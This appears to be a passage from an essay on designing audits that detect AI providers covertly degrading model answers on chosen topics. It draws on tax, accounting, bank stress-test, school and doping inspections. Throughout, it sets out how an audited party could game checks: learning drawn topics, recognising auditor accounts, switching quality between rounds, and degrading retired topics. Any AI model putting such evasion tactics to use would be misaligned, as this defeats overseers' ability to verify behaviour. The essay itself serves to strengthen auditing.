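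A second auditor could instead draw 50 new topics from the same pool. That would check a conclusion about the provider as a whole, but not an accusation about one topic, such as children's medicine. If someone repeats the children's medicine test after publication and finds no gap, they can't tell whether the first auditor was wrong or the provider has since restored the topic. A second auditor who gets the list in confidence and tests in the same week avoids this problem.

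A published list is also useless to testers who don't have access to the model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British government's AI testers until the US government had tested the models, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of a Politico story. Anthropic did not give the British testers Claude Mythos 5.1.

The claim about contesting the findings holds only if an auditor can mistake an innocent gap for covert degradation and the provider has evidence of the mistake. The provider might point to a safeguard it had disclosed or a server fault during the test week. It also needs to know how many topics the auditor tested. Two findings out of 50 topics are unremarkable if the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, but two out of two would be hard to dismiss.

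The provider can get all of this privately. But if it disputes a finding in public, readers can't judge who is right without seeing the questions. Once the provider has seen the questions, the auditor needs new questions and a new account for the next round.

The argument about coverage assumes that if the topic list isn't published, readers of a clean report will think the audit covered more than it did. This seems likely, since few people who hear that a model "passed" will ask which subjects the auditor left out.

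The last claim assumes that auditors have interests of their own and can serve them by choosing topics, even while reporting every answer truthfully. An auditor that depends on the provider for work could pick subjects on which nobody would bother to degrade the model's performance. One that wants publicity could pick subjects where the model is known to be weak, such as molecular notation, and present the weakness as suspicious.

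A list that first appears with the report doesn't rule this out, because the auditor could have chosen the topics after seeing the results.

### What a clean result can support

Suppose an auditor draws 50 topics at random and finds no degradation on any of them. If a share p of all topics is degraded, the chance of such a clean draw is about (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

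This is the 95% upper bound on the degraded share. If the true share were any higher, fewer than one random draw in 20 would contain no degraded topics. With exactly 1,000 topics in total and no repeats in the draw, the bound is 56 topics, or 5.6%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor never misses degradation on a topic it tests. If it recognises only 80% of cases, the bound rises to about 7.3%. The bound also covers the number of topics, not how often users ask about them. If the 56 topics include the most popular ones, they would account for much more than 6% of what people ask.

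The bound holds only if the auditor draws the topics at random from all 1,000. Suppose it instead drew its 50 topics at random from a pool of 200 for which it had expert graders. A clean result would then limit the degraded topics in the pool to 10, but it would be no evidence about the other 800, so as many as 810 of the 1,000 topics could be degraded. If the auditor picked the 50 by hand, a clean result would give no bound, even for the pool.

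Dropping topics is just as damaging. An auditor might draw 60 topics, find degradation on 10, decide that the grading on those 10 was unreliable, and report 50 clean results. A reader would calculate an upper bound of 6% on the share of topics with degradation, when the auditor had found it on 17% of the topics it drew.

An auditor could also drop whole rounds of testing. If 50 of the 1,000 topics are degraded, a random draw of 50 has a 7% chance of missing them all. But an auditor that tests ten separate draws has a 53% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish.

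In all these cases the published report could list the same 50 topics with the same clean scores. The list shows readers which subjects the audit covered. But to know whether the 6% applies, readers also need to know the full set of topics the auditor drew from, how the auditor selected them, and what happened to every topic drawn.

### What secrecy hid in US tax audits

Tax audits show how a hidden selection method can go wrong without anyone intending it. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not disclose the details of how it picks returns to audit, partly so that taxpayers can't adjust their returns to avoid being picked. The IRS does not consider race, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

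The researchers had anonymised data on about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits, but the IRS doesn't record race. They therefore estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name (F), surname (S) and census block group (G), an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. By Bayes' rule,

P(Black | F, S, G) = P(F | Black) × P(S | Black) × P(G | Black) × P(Black) / T

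T is the top line plus the equivalent product for people who are not Black. The formula assumes that first name, surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that included race, and found the estimates reasonably accurate.

They then measured the gap in two ways. First, they weighted each return by the probability that the taxpayer was Black, which gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Second, they fitted a straight line relating audit rates to that probability, which gave a gap of 1.34 points. The North Carolina records indicated that the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it, so the true gap should lie between the two.

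Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2023) reported that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of the audits of those claims.

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 IRS audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which show what the IRS would have found on returns that its usual system skips. They took the EITC claimants in this sample and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of them, the actual audit rate for EITC claims.

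| How the IRS chooses EITC returns | Audit rate for Black claimants | Audit rate for other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

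The government pays refundable credits, such as the EITC, even to people who owe no tax. Looking for overclaimed credits produced a racial disparity close to the real one, while looking for the most unpaid tax reversed it. Overclaims often involved mistakes about who was entitled to claim a child, and these mistakes were more common on Black taxpayers' returns (about 27%, compared with 16% for others). The largest underpayments usually involved business income, and the taxpayers who made them were disproportionately not Black.

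The IRS had practical reasons for this choice. It conducts most EITC audits by post for about $23 each, while auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370. But the choice was a policy decision, and outsiders could not see its effects.

Secrecy about selection, the privacy of tax returns and the lack of data on race all made the disparity hard to see. According to Stanford HAI, the breakthrough came from a 2021 order from President Biden that made federal agencies assess whether their programmes were fair to different racial groups. Treasury economists then gave the Stanford team access to the data. Even then, IRS policy limited what the researchers could publish about the selection process. They had to infer its aim from public documents and from how closely their simulations matched the real audits. They also suspected that the prediction model itself made the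 disparity worse, but confidentiality kept them from exploring the model's details.

Four months after Stanford published the first version of the study, Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the Senate that the agency's initial findings indicated that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates. According to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the IRS had been taking too many cases from some categories, and now picks the most productive cases as returns come in. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, a summary of a review by Treasury inspectors, confirms that the agency cut these audits and developed two new selection models. But the inspectors found that it had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity.

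The study supports checking an auditor's work more than it supports publishing the auditor's rules. The IRS never released its selection formula, but the researchers found the disparity by comparing records of past audits with a random sample. An AI auditor could supply both kinds of data after each round without telling the provider the next round's topics.

AI auditors face a similar temptation to test topics that are cheap to grade. Software can grade arithmetic, but grading medical answers may require doctors. An auditor that preferred topics software can grade, without disclosing it, would rarely catch a provider that degraded medical advice, and might never notice that it was favouring that provider.

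### When fear of gaming is an excuse

Organisations that make decisions by algorithm often say they can't explain how the algorithm works because people would game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that this claim can be true and still serve the organisation's own interests. They treat the organisation as an agent that acts on behalf of the public, its principal. Agents sometimes put their own interests first, and secrecy about how they make decisions makes this harder to notice. An organisation might be hiding bias, or a cheap and inaccurate method.

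Cofone and Strandburg point out that people can game an algorithm only if it relies on an imperfect proxy for what it is meant to measure. They must also be able to change the features it uses, and the change must be worth the effort or expense and improve their score without making them more deserving. If any of these conditions is missing, disclosure carries little risk. For example, someone who repays their debts after learning how a lender scores applicants hasn't gamed the score, because they have become more creditworthy.

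Here the auditor is the decision-maker and the provider is the party it judges. Announcing the drawn topics before the test meets every condition for secrecy, so the auditor is right to hide them. But telling the provider that topics are picked by lottery, with equal chances, gives it nothing useful to change, so an auditor would need a different reason to hide the selection method.

Cofone and Strandburg's test for when disclosure is due starts with the algorithm's error rates, which an organisation can usually publish without helping anyone game the system. If the rates differ greatly between social groups, or if one kind of mistake is much more common than the other, they would presume that the organisation must disclose more, unless it can explain the pattern. Even then, it might not have to disclose everything to everyone. For example, it might publish the error rates but show the code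 only to regulators.

An audit can mistakenly accuse an honest provider or clear a dishonest one. An auditor that wanted to keep its clients might make the second mistake far more often. Nobody knows the error rates, because nobody knows which topics providers have degraded. The IRS could use random audits to find out what its usual system missed. An AI auditor could instead let outsiders give it a test model deliberately weakened on some topics, then publish how many of those topics it found and how many false accusations it made.

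A lopsided error rate is only a reason to ask questions, because an auditor might sensibly accept more missed cases to avoid damaging an honest company. The presumption therefore has to be rebuttable, and the auditor should have to give its reasons.

### The unpublished US framework

The US government now tests some of the most powerful AI models under rules that the public can't read. President Trump ordered the arrangement on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order has two relevant parts:

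- Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which ones are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Agencies must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order does not classify this framework.

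The White House announced in August that it had completed the framework on time, but didn't publish it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that went to Washington to review it on August 4 (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

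The companies under test can therefore see a framework that the public can't. This reverses the usual argument for secrecy, which is about keeping information from those companies.

The reasons for hiding the benchmarks are better. Detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers, and a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them to avoid the "covered" label. These reasons seem less applicable to the whole framework, though outsiders can't judge that without reading it.

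The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the secrecy defeats the purpose of evaluation, which is to give the public an independent opinion on whether a developer's safety claims are sound. Without knowing the criteria or the evaluators, people can't tell whether a model passed on its merits or because its maker had political friends. The same doubt arises when the government blocks a model, as it did in June by placing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cato accepted that some details should stay classified, but saw no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria.

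Cato went further and called a framework like this worse than none, which seems too strong. The order's stated aims include making computer systems harder to attack, and a secret test can help with that if it finds a weakness that the developer then fixes. But a secret test can't reassure the public much. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say which companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the review "productive".

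The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's concern that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers got them early, without oversight from Congress or the public. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but outsiders can't tell how voluntary the process is in practice without the framework's text.

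On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages and include the seven-page framework itself. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the refusal letter and its accompanying index. The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and also cited a cybersecurity law and the confidentiality of official deliberations. Most of the other records were emails to AI companies about which partners could have early access, and the government said these drew on confidential customer lists. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

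The August remark implied that the framework was unclassified, which fits poorly with the national security argument. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed.

The government has also become less open about its other AI tests. *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by N+, reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has stopped publishing its safety reports. In August, Congress began asking why.

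### What an auditor should report

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard form of disclosure in *Audit Cards*. They reviewed published AI evaluations and found that most left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. An audit card would report and justify six things: who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered, how the auditor carried it out, what access and resources the auditor had, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and who could review the results.

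An auditor could publish such a card with its report, after the test. For an audit of covert degradation, the card might state that the auditor drew 50 of 1,000 topics by lottery, dropped two because its graders disagreed, took no money from the provider, and let the provider respond to the findings before publication. Disclosing the two dropped topics matters because, if they were degraded and the other 48 were clean, the 95% upper bound on the share of degraded topics would be about 12%, instead of the 6% calculated without them.

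## What regulators publish and what they hold back

Regulators of accountants, banks, schools and athletes can't check everything either, and they have made different choices about what to reveal before a test.

| Regime | Public before the test | Hidden, and until when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspections of accounting firms | The standards that audits must meet, and broad priorities | Which audits inspectors will check, until they notify the firm | Staff leaked the list to KPMG, whose results improved |
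| US stress tests of large banks | The hypothetical recession and, since the latest reforms, the full models | The models' exact equations, until the reforms | The new models first affect banks' requirements in 2027 |
| School inspections in England | The inspection handbook | The date and, until 2025, the subjects for close study, until the day before | The inspectorate stopped singling out subjects |
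| Drug tests in sport | The list of banned substances | Who gives a sample and when, until the tester arrives | Few tests are positive, but doping seems to be much more common |

### The list that KPMG obtained

Companies that sell shares to the American public must have an accounting firm audit their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects a selection of those audits. The accounting firm's role here is like that of an AI provider, and the PCAOB inspectors' role is like that of the auditor of an AI model.

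The firms know what standards their work has to meet, but the PCAOB keeps its inspection targets confidential until it notifies a firm. It also keeps its method for choosing them confidential. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, describes how this confidentiality was breached. KPMG admitted the facts in the order.

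The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits in its 2013 inspections, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. In April 2015 KPMG engaged a consultant to predict which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect in 2016. The following month it hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected KPMG. Sweet brought confidential files with him, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection in 2015, the criteria for choosing those audits, and the focus areas for each inspection.

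KPMG could change little by the time it got the list, because it had already locked the working papers, the files that document an audit, for all but two of the audits listed. But Sweet told some of the partners in charge why the PCAOB had picked their audits, which helped them prepare for the inspectors' questions. Sweet also gave the PCAOB's selection criteria to the consultant, who could then use them in predictions for 2016.

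The next leak came in March 2016, when Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector angry about missing a promotion, phoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had moved to KPMG, and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its reports on those audits, but professional standards gave it 45 days to finish assembling the files. Senior staff reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list and suggested revisions. To hide the reason, they told the partners on all 35 bank audits in an internal monitoring programme that the reviewers needed more information.

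In earlier years the PCAOB had often criticised how KPMG checked banks' allowances for bad loans. In 2016 its inspectors made no such criticism. They also marked two audits as examples of especially good work, both among those whose papers Sweet had reviewed. After KPMG reported the leak, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the same area in six of them.

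If the normal deficiency rate was 60%, seven clean results would occur by chance about one time in 600. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the PCAOB may not have picked the replacements at random, and inspectors may have looked harder after learning of the leak. Even so, it is unusually direct evidence of how much better a firm can look when it knows what inspectors will check.

In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 audits. Many were at an earlier stage, so KPMG had more scope to improve the papers. A partner became suspicious when Sweet warned her about an inspection. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, but that also covered a separate scandal in which staff cheated on training exams, so the order doesn't show what the penalty for the stolen lists alone would have been.

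### Why the secrecy failed

Several senior people at KPMG risked their careers to get the PCAOB's list of which KPMG audits it would inspect, which supports the argument for keeping a draw secret. But the PCAOB did keep the list secret, and KPMG still got it three years in a row. Sweet and Holder left the PCAOB for KPMG, a firm they had inspected, and took what they knew with them. Wada stayed at the PCAOB but had a friend at KPMG. AI auditors may be just as vulnerable to leaks, because they and the AI providers want to hire the same specialists.

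An auditor can reduce the risk of a leak by drawing the topics as late as possible. KPMG benefited from a leak in 2016 because the PCAOB's list existed while the firm could still edit its files. If an auditor draws its topics on the morning of the test, an employee who left the week before can't take the list to a provider.

Random selection also leaves less information to steal, because a lottery with equal odds has no selection criteria to leak. The PCAOB's criteria were valuable because its staff chose audits by judgement.

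KPMG closed part of the gap by changing its policy to lock electronic working papers within two business days of issuing a report. An AI auditor can do the equivalent by saving every answer as it arrives, so that the provider can't improve it later.

In recent years, PCAOB staff have published annual notes on inspection priorities, which name industries and areas of audit work but not the companies whose audits they will inspect. The PCAOB also picks some audits at random to make its choices less predictable. If a firm reads that inspectors are interested in banks, it has to improve all its bank audits to be safe, whereas KPMG in 2016 could concentrate on seven.

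### How the Federal Reserve tests banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It has recently gone further towards disclosure than the other three regimes, despite strong objections from one of its governors.

A stress test has two main parts, a scenario and a set of models. The scenario is an imaginary recession described by 28 economic variables. The Federal Reserve (2026) published the 2026 scenario in February. In it, unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by about 30%, and commercial property prices fall by 39%. The models are equations that estimate how such a recession would affect each bank. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes 21 of them, which together project a bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. The scenario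 resembles the test questions in an AI audit, and the models resemble the scoring rule.

The result affects how much capital, mostly shareholders' money, the bank must hold against losses. The Federal Reserve calculates a "stress capital buffer" as

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + planned dividends

Each term is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the dividends cover four quarters. A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9.5% in the imaginary recession, and plans dividends worth 0.5% has a buffer of 3%. If it has $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, making the projected fall half a percentage point smaller reduces the capital it needs by $2.5 billion, which gives it a strong reason to study the models.

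Before the reforms, the Board of Governors, which runs the Federal Reserve, published the scenario by February 15 each year. From 2019 it also described the general structure of the models and listed their most important variables, but didn't publish the full equations. A bank therefore knew what recession it would be tested against but couldn't calculate its score exactly.

The usual argument for keeping the models secret was that banks would otherwise buy assets whose risk the models underestimated, a problem that Leitner and Williams analysed. Banks objected that they could not plan for a requirement they could not calculate. On December 23, 2024, the Board announced that it would seek public comment on the models. Banking groups sued the next day, and Hintze (2026) recounts their complaint that the opaque models produced volatile results. Michelle Bowman, now the Board's vice chair for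 supervision, later regretted that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

### The case for publishing the models

In October 2025 the Board proposed to publish the models' equations, variables and coefficients, along with their limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It would also invite comments every year on the scenario and on any important change to the models.

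*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a staff memo to the governors, gives the reasons for disclosure. It would give people more confidence that the tests were fair and let outsiders suggest improvements to the models. Banks would get fewer surprises and could plan better. Investors and rating agencies could judge a bank's risks more accurately.

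Most of these benefits depend on people knowing how the Board scores banks. An AI auditor could get similar benefits by publishing its grading method, without naming the topics it will draw.

The Board also proposed to limit its own choice of scenario. For example, it would raise the gap between mortgage rates and the ten-year government bond yield by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, to at least 3 points. If the gap started at 2.2 points, banks would know that the scenario's peak would be between 3 and 3.8 points. The Board considered a fixed rise of 1 point with the same floor, which would have been even more predictable, but it preferred to keep some room to respond to new risks.

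### Barr's objections

Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would use the published models, whether by moving into riskier assets whose losses the models underestimate, making temporary changes to look safer, or buying short-lived loss protection that they could not realistically maintain in a crisis. If many banks bought the same favoured assets, the test could create a new risk to the whole financial system.

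Barr also complained that the Board acknowledged gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. That is a serious gap in the case for disclosure, but it doesn't show that disclosure would do more harm than good, and Barr didn't give an estimate either.

Some of the objections are to public comment more than to publication. Banks have reason to complain only about models that make them hold more capital, and Barr argued that over many years such comments would push requirements down. An AI auditor that invited providers to comment on its scoring rule would have the same problem. It could still publish the rule without promising to revise it in response, or make sure that users' groups commented too.

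Barr pointed to changes that already favoured banks. With the new models for credit, trading and operational losses, the 2024 or 2025 tests would have projected capital ratios about one percentage point higher, or roughly $115 billion. The Board expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would rely on banks' own estimates, which they could make more optimistic. These disputes are about how strict the models are, so the $115 billion does not measure gaming.

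Another worry was that the tests would become slow to change. The Board would have to seek comment on any new model that could move one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1. Aiken and colleagues accepted that this could delay improvements while risks built up in areas where the test was lenient. They also accepted that banks might come to rely on the Board's models instead of their own, so that they would all miss the same risks. An AI provider might similarly stop looking for faults in its models and run only the auditor's published tests.

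Finally, Barr objected that the Board was publishing the models while still asking for comments on whether it should. Even if the comments persuaded the Board that disclosure was a mistake, the banks would already have the equations. An auditor that is unsure how much to publish can start with less and add more later.

*Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that Barr's own alternative was to separate the stress test results from the level of capital a bank must hold. A bank would then gain less by gaming the test. An AI auditor could likewise run some tests only to learn about a model, with no penalty, but such tests would deter less.

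### The final rules and the answer to gaming

The Board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on September 30, 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, describes the final rules as largely the same as the proposals. It also reports that Barr dissented, warning that the country would be relying on a test that lacked credibility and could no longer properly assess the largest banks.

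The Board's most useful proposal against gaming is to start the test from a bank's balance sheet on September 30 instead of December 31. The Board used to publish the scenario after the balance sheet date, by February 15, but under the new process the public would see a draft around October 15. If the test still started from December 31, banks would have more than two months after seeing the draft to rearrange their balance sheets. With the earlier date, they would see the draft too late to change the balance sheet being tested.

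The 2026 test lacked this protection because the Board published the draft scenario in October 2025, when the starting date was still December 31. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* notes that Governor Lisa Cook recognised banks might adjust their balance sheets, but they had less to gain because the Board had frozen their capital buffers until 2027. Governor Barr dissented from the freeze as well, in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), calling it an example of the stagnation he expected public comment on models to cause.

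All 32 banks passed in June. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that their combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, the smallest decline since the Board reformed the tests in 2020. The Federal Reserve (2026) attributed the better result to higher interest income, and the Board had mostly kept the previous year's models, so the result need not reflect the gaming that Barr had predicted. Because the buffers were frozen, the 2026 results are poor evidence about gaming either way.

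Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market crashes each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. A bank that has protected itself against only one type of crash may still do badly.

Starting in 2028, the Board will also average each bank's last two results, which it expects will help cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging does little to discourage gaming, because a bank that uses a trick to improve one year's result by 1 point lowers its requirement by half a point in each of two years, for about the same total gain.

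The change of date stops a bank from reacting to a particular scenario, but none of these measures stops it from using the published equations to find a type of loan whose risk the models always underestimate and holding that type every year. Similarly, a provider that knew an AI auditor's reporting threshold could stay just below it in every round, so an auditor that publishes the threshold should check separately for large numbers of small gaps.

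### One day's notice for English schools

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, used to study a few subjects closely in what it called "deep dives". Under its 2019 framework, inspectors typically talked to the teacher in charge of a subject, visited lessons, looked at pupils' work and interviewed pupils. They used what they found in those subjects to judge the whole curriculum.

The lead inspector phoned the head teacher on the school day before the visit and discussed which subjects the inspection would cover. Primary schools knew that reading would always be one of them. The rest were harder to predict, so a school that wanted to be safe had to prepare every subject.

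Until 2005, Ofsted gave schools several weeks' notice of an inspection. It then cut this to a few days, and from 2012 it usually told schools only the day before, which gave them less time to make themselves look better than usual. In 2014 Ofsted considered inspecting all schools without notice, but decided to keep such visits for cases of serious concern. A day's notice lets the head be there and arrange for teachers to meet inspectors.

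This notice was fairly safe because pupils' books and what pupils remember are hard to fake in one day. Staff can tidy the displays and rehearse what they will tell the inspectors, but they can't give 11-year-olds the four years of history lessons they should have had.

But the unpredictability burdened honest schools. In a small primary school, one teacher might be responsible for several subjects and have to be ready to discuss any of them. Ofsted dropped deep dives from its lighter inspections in 2024, then removed them altogether in the framework that took effect in November 2025. Inspectors now look at the curriculum and teaching more broadly, and discuss the school's own priorities with its leaders. Ofsted made the change to reduce pressure on staff, so it isn't evidence that schools were gaming the choice of subjects.

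Ofsted has also made the timing of its inspections more predictable. Since September 2024, it has normally phoned schools on a Monday about a visit that starts on Tuesday, so a school that gets no call on Monday can expect no inspection that week. This does little harm to Ofsted's inspections, because a school won't abandon its history curriculum on Tuesday and restore it by the following Monday. An AI provider that could tell on Monday that it wouldn't be audited that week could degrade its model from Tuesday to Sunday each time.

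### Public bans and surprise tests in sport

Anti-doping rules in sport are public, but the testing is kept hidden. The World Anti-Doping Agency publishes its list of banned substances and methods and updates it at least once a year. Athletes need the list because they are responsible for any banned substance testers find in their bodies, even if they took it by accident.

The list names particular drugs, but many of its categories also cover substances with a similar chemical structure or biological effect. Otherwise, a chemist could slightly alter a banned steroid and sell it as legal. An AI auditor could similarly forbid covert degradation in general, without listing every technique or topic. The provider would then know what is forbidden without learning which topics the auditor will test.

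A public ban doesn't help if tests can't detect violations. In the early 2000s, some athletes used THG, a steroid designed to escape standard tests. Anti-doping officials learned of it in 2003, when a coach sent them a used syringe. As with Volkswagen, the discovery came from outside routine testing. Once a laboratory had identified the drug, it could develop a test and check samples that athletes had already given.

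Athletes usually get no warning of a drug test. Those whom officials most want to test must say where they will be each day and name a one-hour period when a tester can find them. Three failures within a year, such as missing a test or not filing the information, can lead to a ban of up to two years. Without this penalty, an athlete who had just taken a banned drug could avoid the test by not answering the door. An AI auditor needs similar protection, because a provider could block an account it suspects of auditing.

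Anti-doping organisations can also keep samples for up to ten years and retest them with better methods. Retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics revealed doping by more than 100 athletes. An AI auditor can store answers even more easily, then regrade them when it has better graders or learns of a new kind of degradation.

It is less clear how well the system deters doping. Laboratories report banned substances in only about 1% of samples. Researchers who anonymously surveyed athletes at the 2011 world athletics championships estimated that more than 40% had doped in the previous year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an athlete who doped in January can test clean in August, and survey estimates on such a sensitive subject are uncertain. But the difference is large enough to suggest that surprise alone doesn't make detection likely. Tests also have to be frequent,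 well timed and able to detect the drugs athletes use.

### How quickly an AI provider can change

The provider of an AI model can react much faster than most of these regulated parties. When Anthropic changed its mind about Fable's silent safeguard, it took two days to announce that users would see the safeguard. A provider that had prepared both versions in advance could switch between them in minutes, or choose one for each request. A bank can't change its thirty-year mortgages that quickly, and a school can't fix a weak curriculum that quickly either.

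An inspector can safely give notice if it is shorter than the time the inspected party needs to change what the inspector measures. A day is too little time to teach a subject, which takes years. A few weeks' notice was enough for KPMG to revise the papers for seven audits. An AI provider may need only hours to make such changes, so an auditor should collect the answers before announcing which topics it has drawn.

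A bank's trading desk resembles a hosted model in this respect, because it can buy and sell positions within hours. The Federal Reserve Board tests loans as they stand at the end of a quarter, but it chooses the date for trading positions. The old rules let it choose any date in a five-month window, and the 2025 proposal widened the window to a year. If the Board names the date only after it has passed, a bank would have to keep its trading risks low all year to be sure of a good result.

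Changing back also costs an AI provider less than it costs a bank. A bank that sells risky loans before a test really is safer until it buys more, and both transactions cost money. A drug can stay in an athlete's body for days or weeks, so a test on Thursday may reveal something taken on Monday. But once an AI provider restores full quality, its new answers contain no trace of the earlier degradation, so an auditor who arrives a day late would find nothing unless someone had saved the old answers.

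An AI auditor has an advantage over the other inspectors because it can look like a customer. An Ofsted inspector can't sit unnoticed at the back of a class, and an athlete always knows when someone has taken a sample. An AI auditor can spread its 400 questions on a topic over several weeks and accounts, so the provider is less likely to notice the test.

AI models can change quickly, which also limits how long a clean audit result stays useful. A good school inspection is still informative a year later, because the same teachers are probably teaching much the same curriculum. A clean AI audit covers only the period in which the auditor asked its questions, and the provider could start degrading the model's answers on those topics the next day.

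## Changing the topics from round to round

A clean result goes out of date quickly, so an auditor has to keep testing. If it tests the same 50 topics every time, the provider will learn which 50 to keep at full quality. The auditor can avoid this by rotating topics, which means replacing some or all of the drawn topics between rounds.

### Two ways to rotate

Suppose again that there are 1,000 topics and the auditor tests 50 per round. It could draw from all 1,000 each time, so a topic from one round might come up again in the next. Or it could retire each topic after testing it and draw only from the rest.

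If the auditor draws topics at random from the full list of 1,000 each round, some will go untested for a long time. A topic has a 95% chance of being left out of any one round, so its chance of being left out of r rounds in a row is 0.95^r, or about 60% after 10 rounds and 36% after 20. Even after 90 rounds, the auditor would on average have missed about ten topics. If the auditor instead removes topics from the list once they are used, it covers all 1,000 in 20 rounds.

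| Rounds completed | Topics never tested, with fresh draws (average) | Topics never tested, if used topics retire | Retired topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 950 | 50 |
| 5 | 774 | 750 | 250 |
| 10 | 599 | 500 | 500 |
| 19 | 377 | 50 | 950 |
| 20 | 358 | 0 | 1,000 |

Retiring topics works well against a provider that ignores past audits. If such a provider has degraded a single topic, the auditor will reach it after 10.5 rounds on average, compared with 20 if it drew topics afresh each round. But full coverage has limited value because it takes 20 rounds, or five years at four rounds a year, and by then the provider has long since replaced the models tested in the early rounds.

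Fresh draws are also more likely to find degradation when repeated. In the earlier example with 20 degraded topics, the chance rises from 56% in one round to 96% in four. With a single degraded topic, it rises from 4% in one round to 34% in ten. These figures assume that the provider leaves the same topics degraded and hasn't identified the auditor. If the auditor uses the same account every time, a provider that recognizes the account could cause every round to fail.

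### Keeping used topics in the pool

The last column of the table shows the problem with retiring topics. After 10 rounds, a provider that knows which topics the auditor has used can degrade all 500 of them without any risk, because no later test will cover them. This is true whatever the auditor's budget.

A patient provider can do this from the second round onwards. It has 50 safe topics in round 2, 100 in round 3, and 950 in round 20. Over the whole cycle, that adds up to 9,500 of the 20,000 combinations of topic and round, so the provider could degrade almost half of them without ever failing a test.

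The remaining topics also become easier to predict. In round 11, each has a 10% chance of being drawn. By round 20, only 50 are left and the auditor must test them all, so the provider knows the draw in advance.

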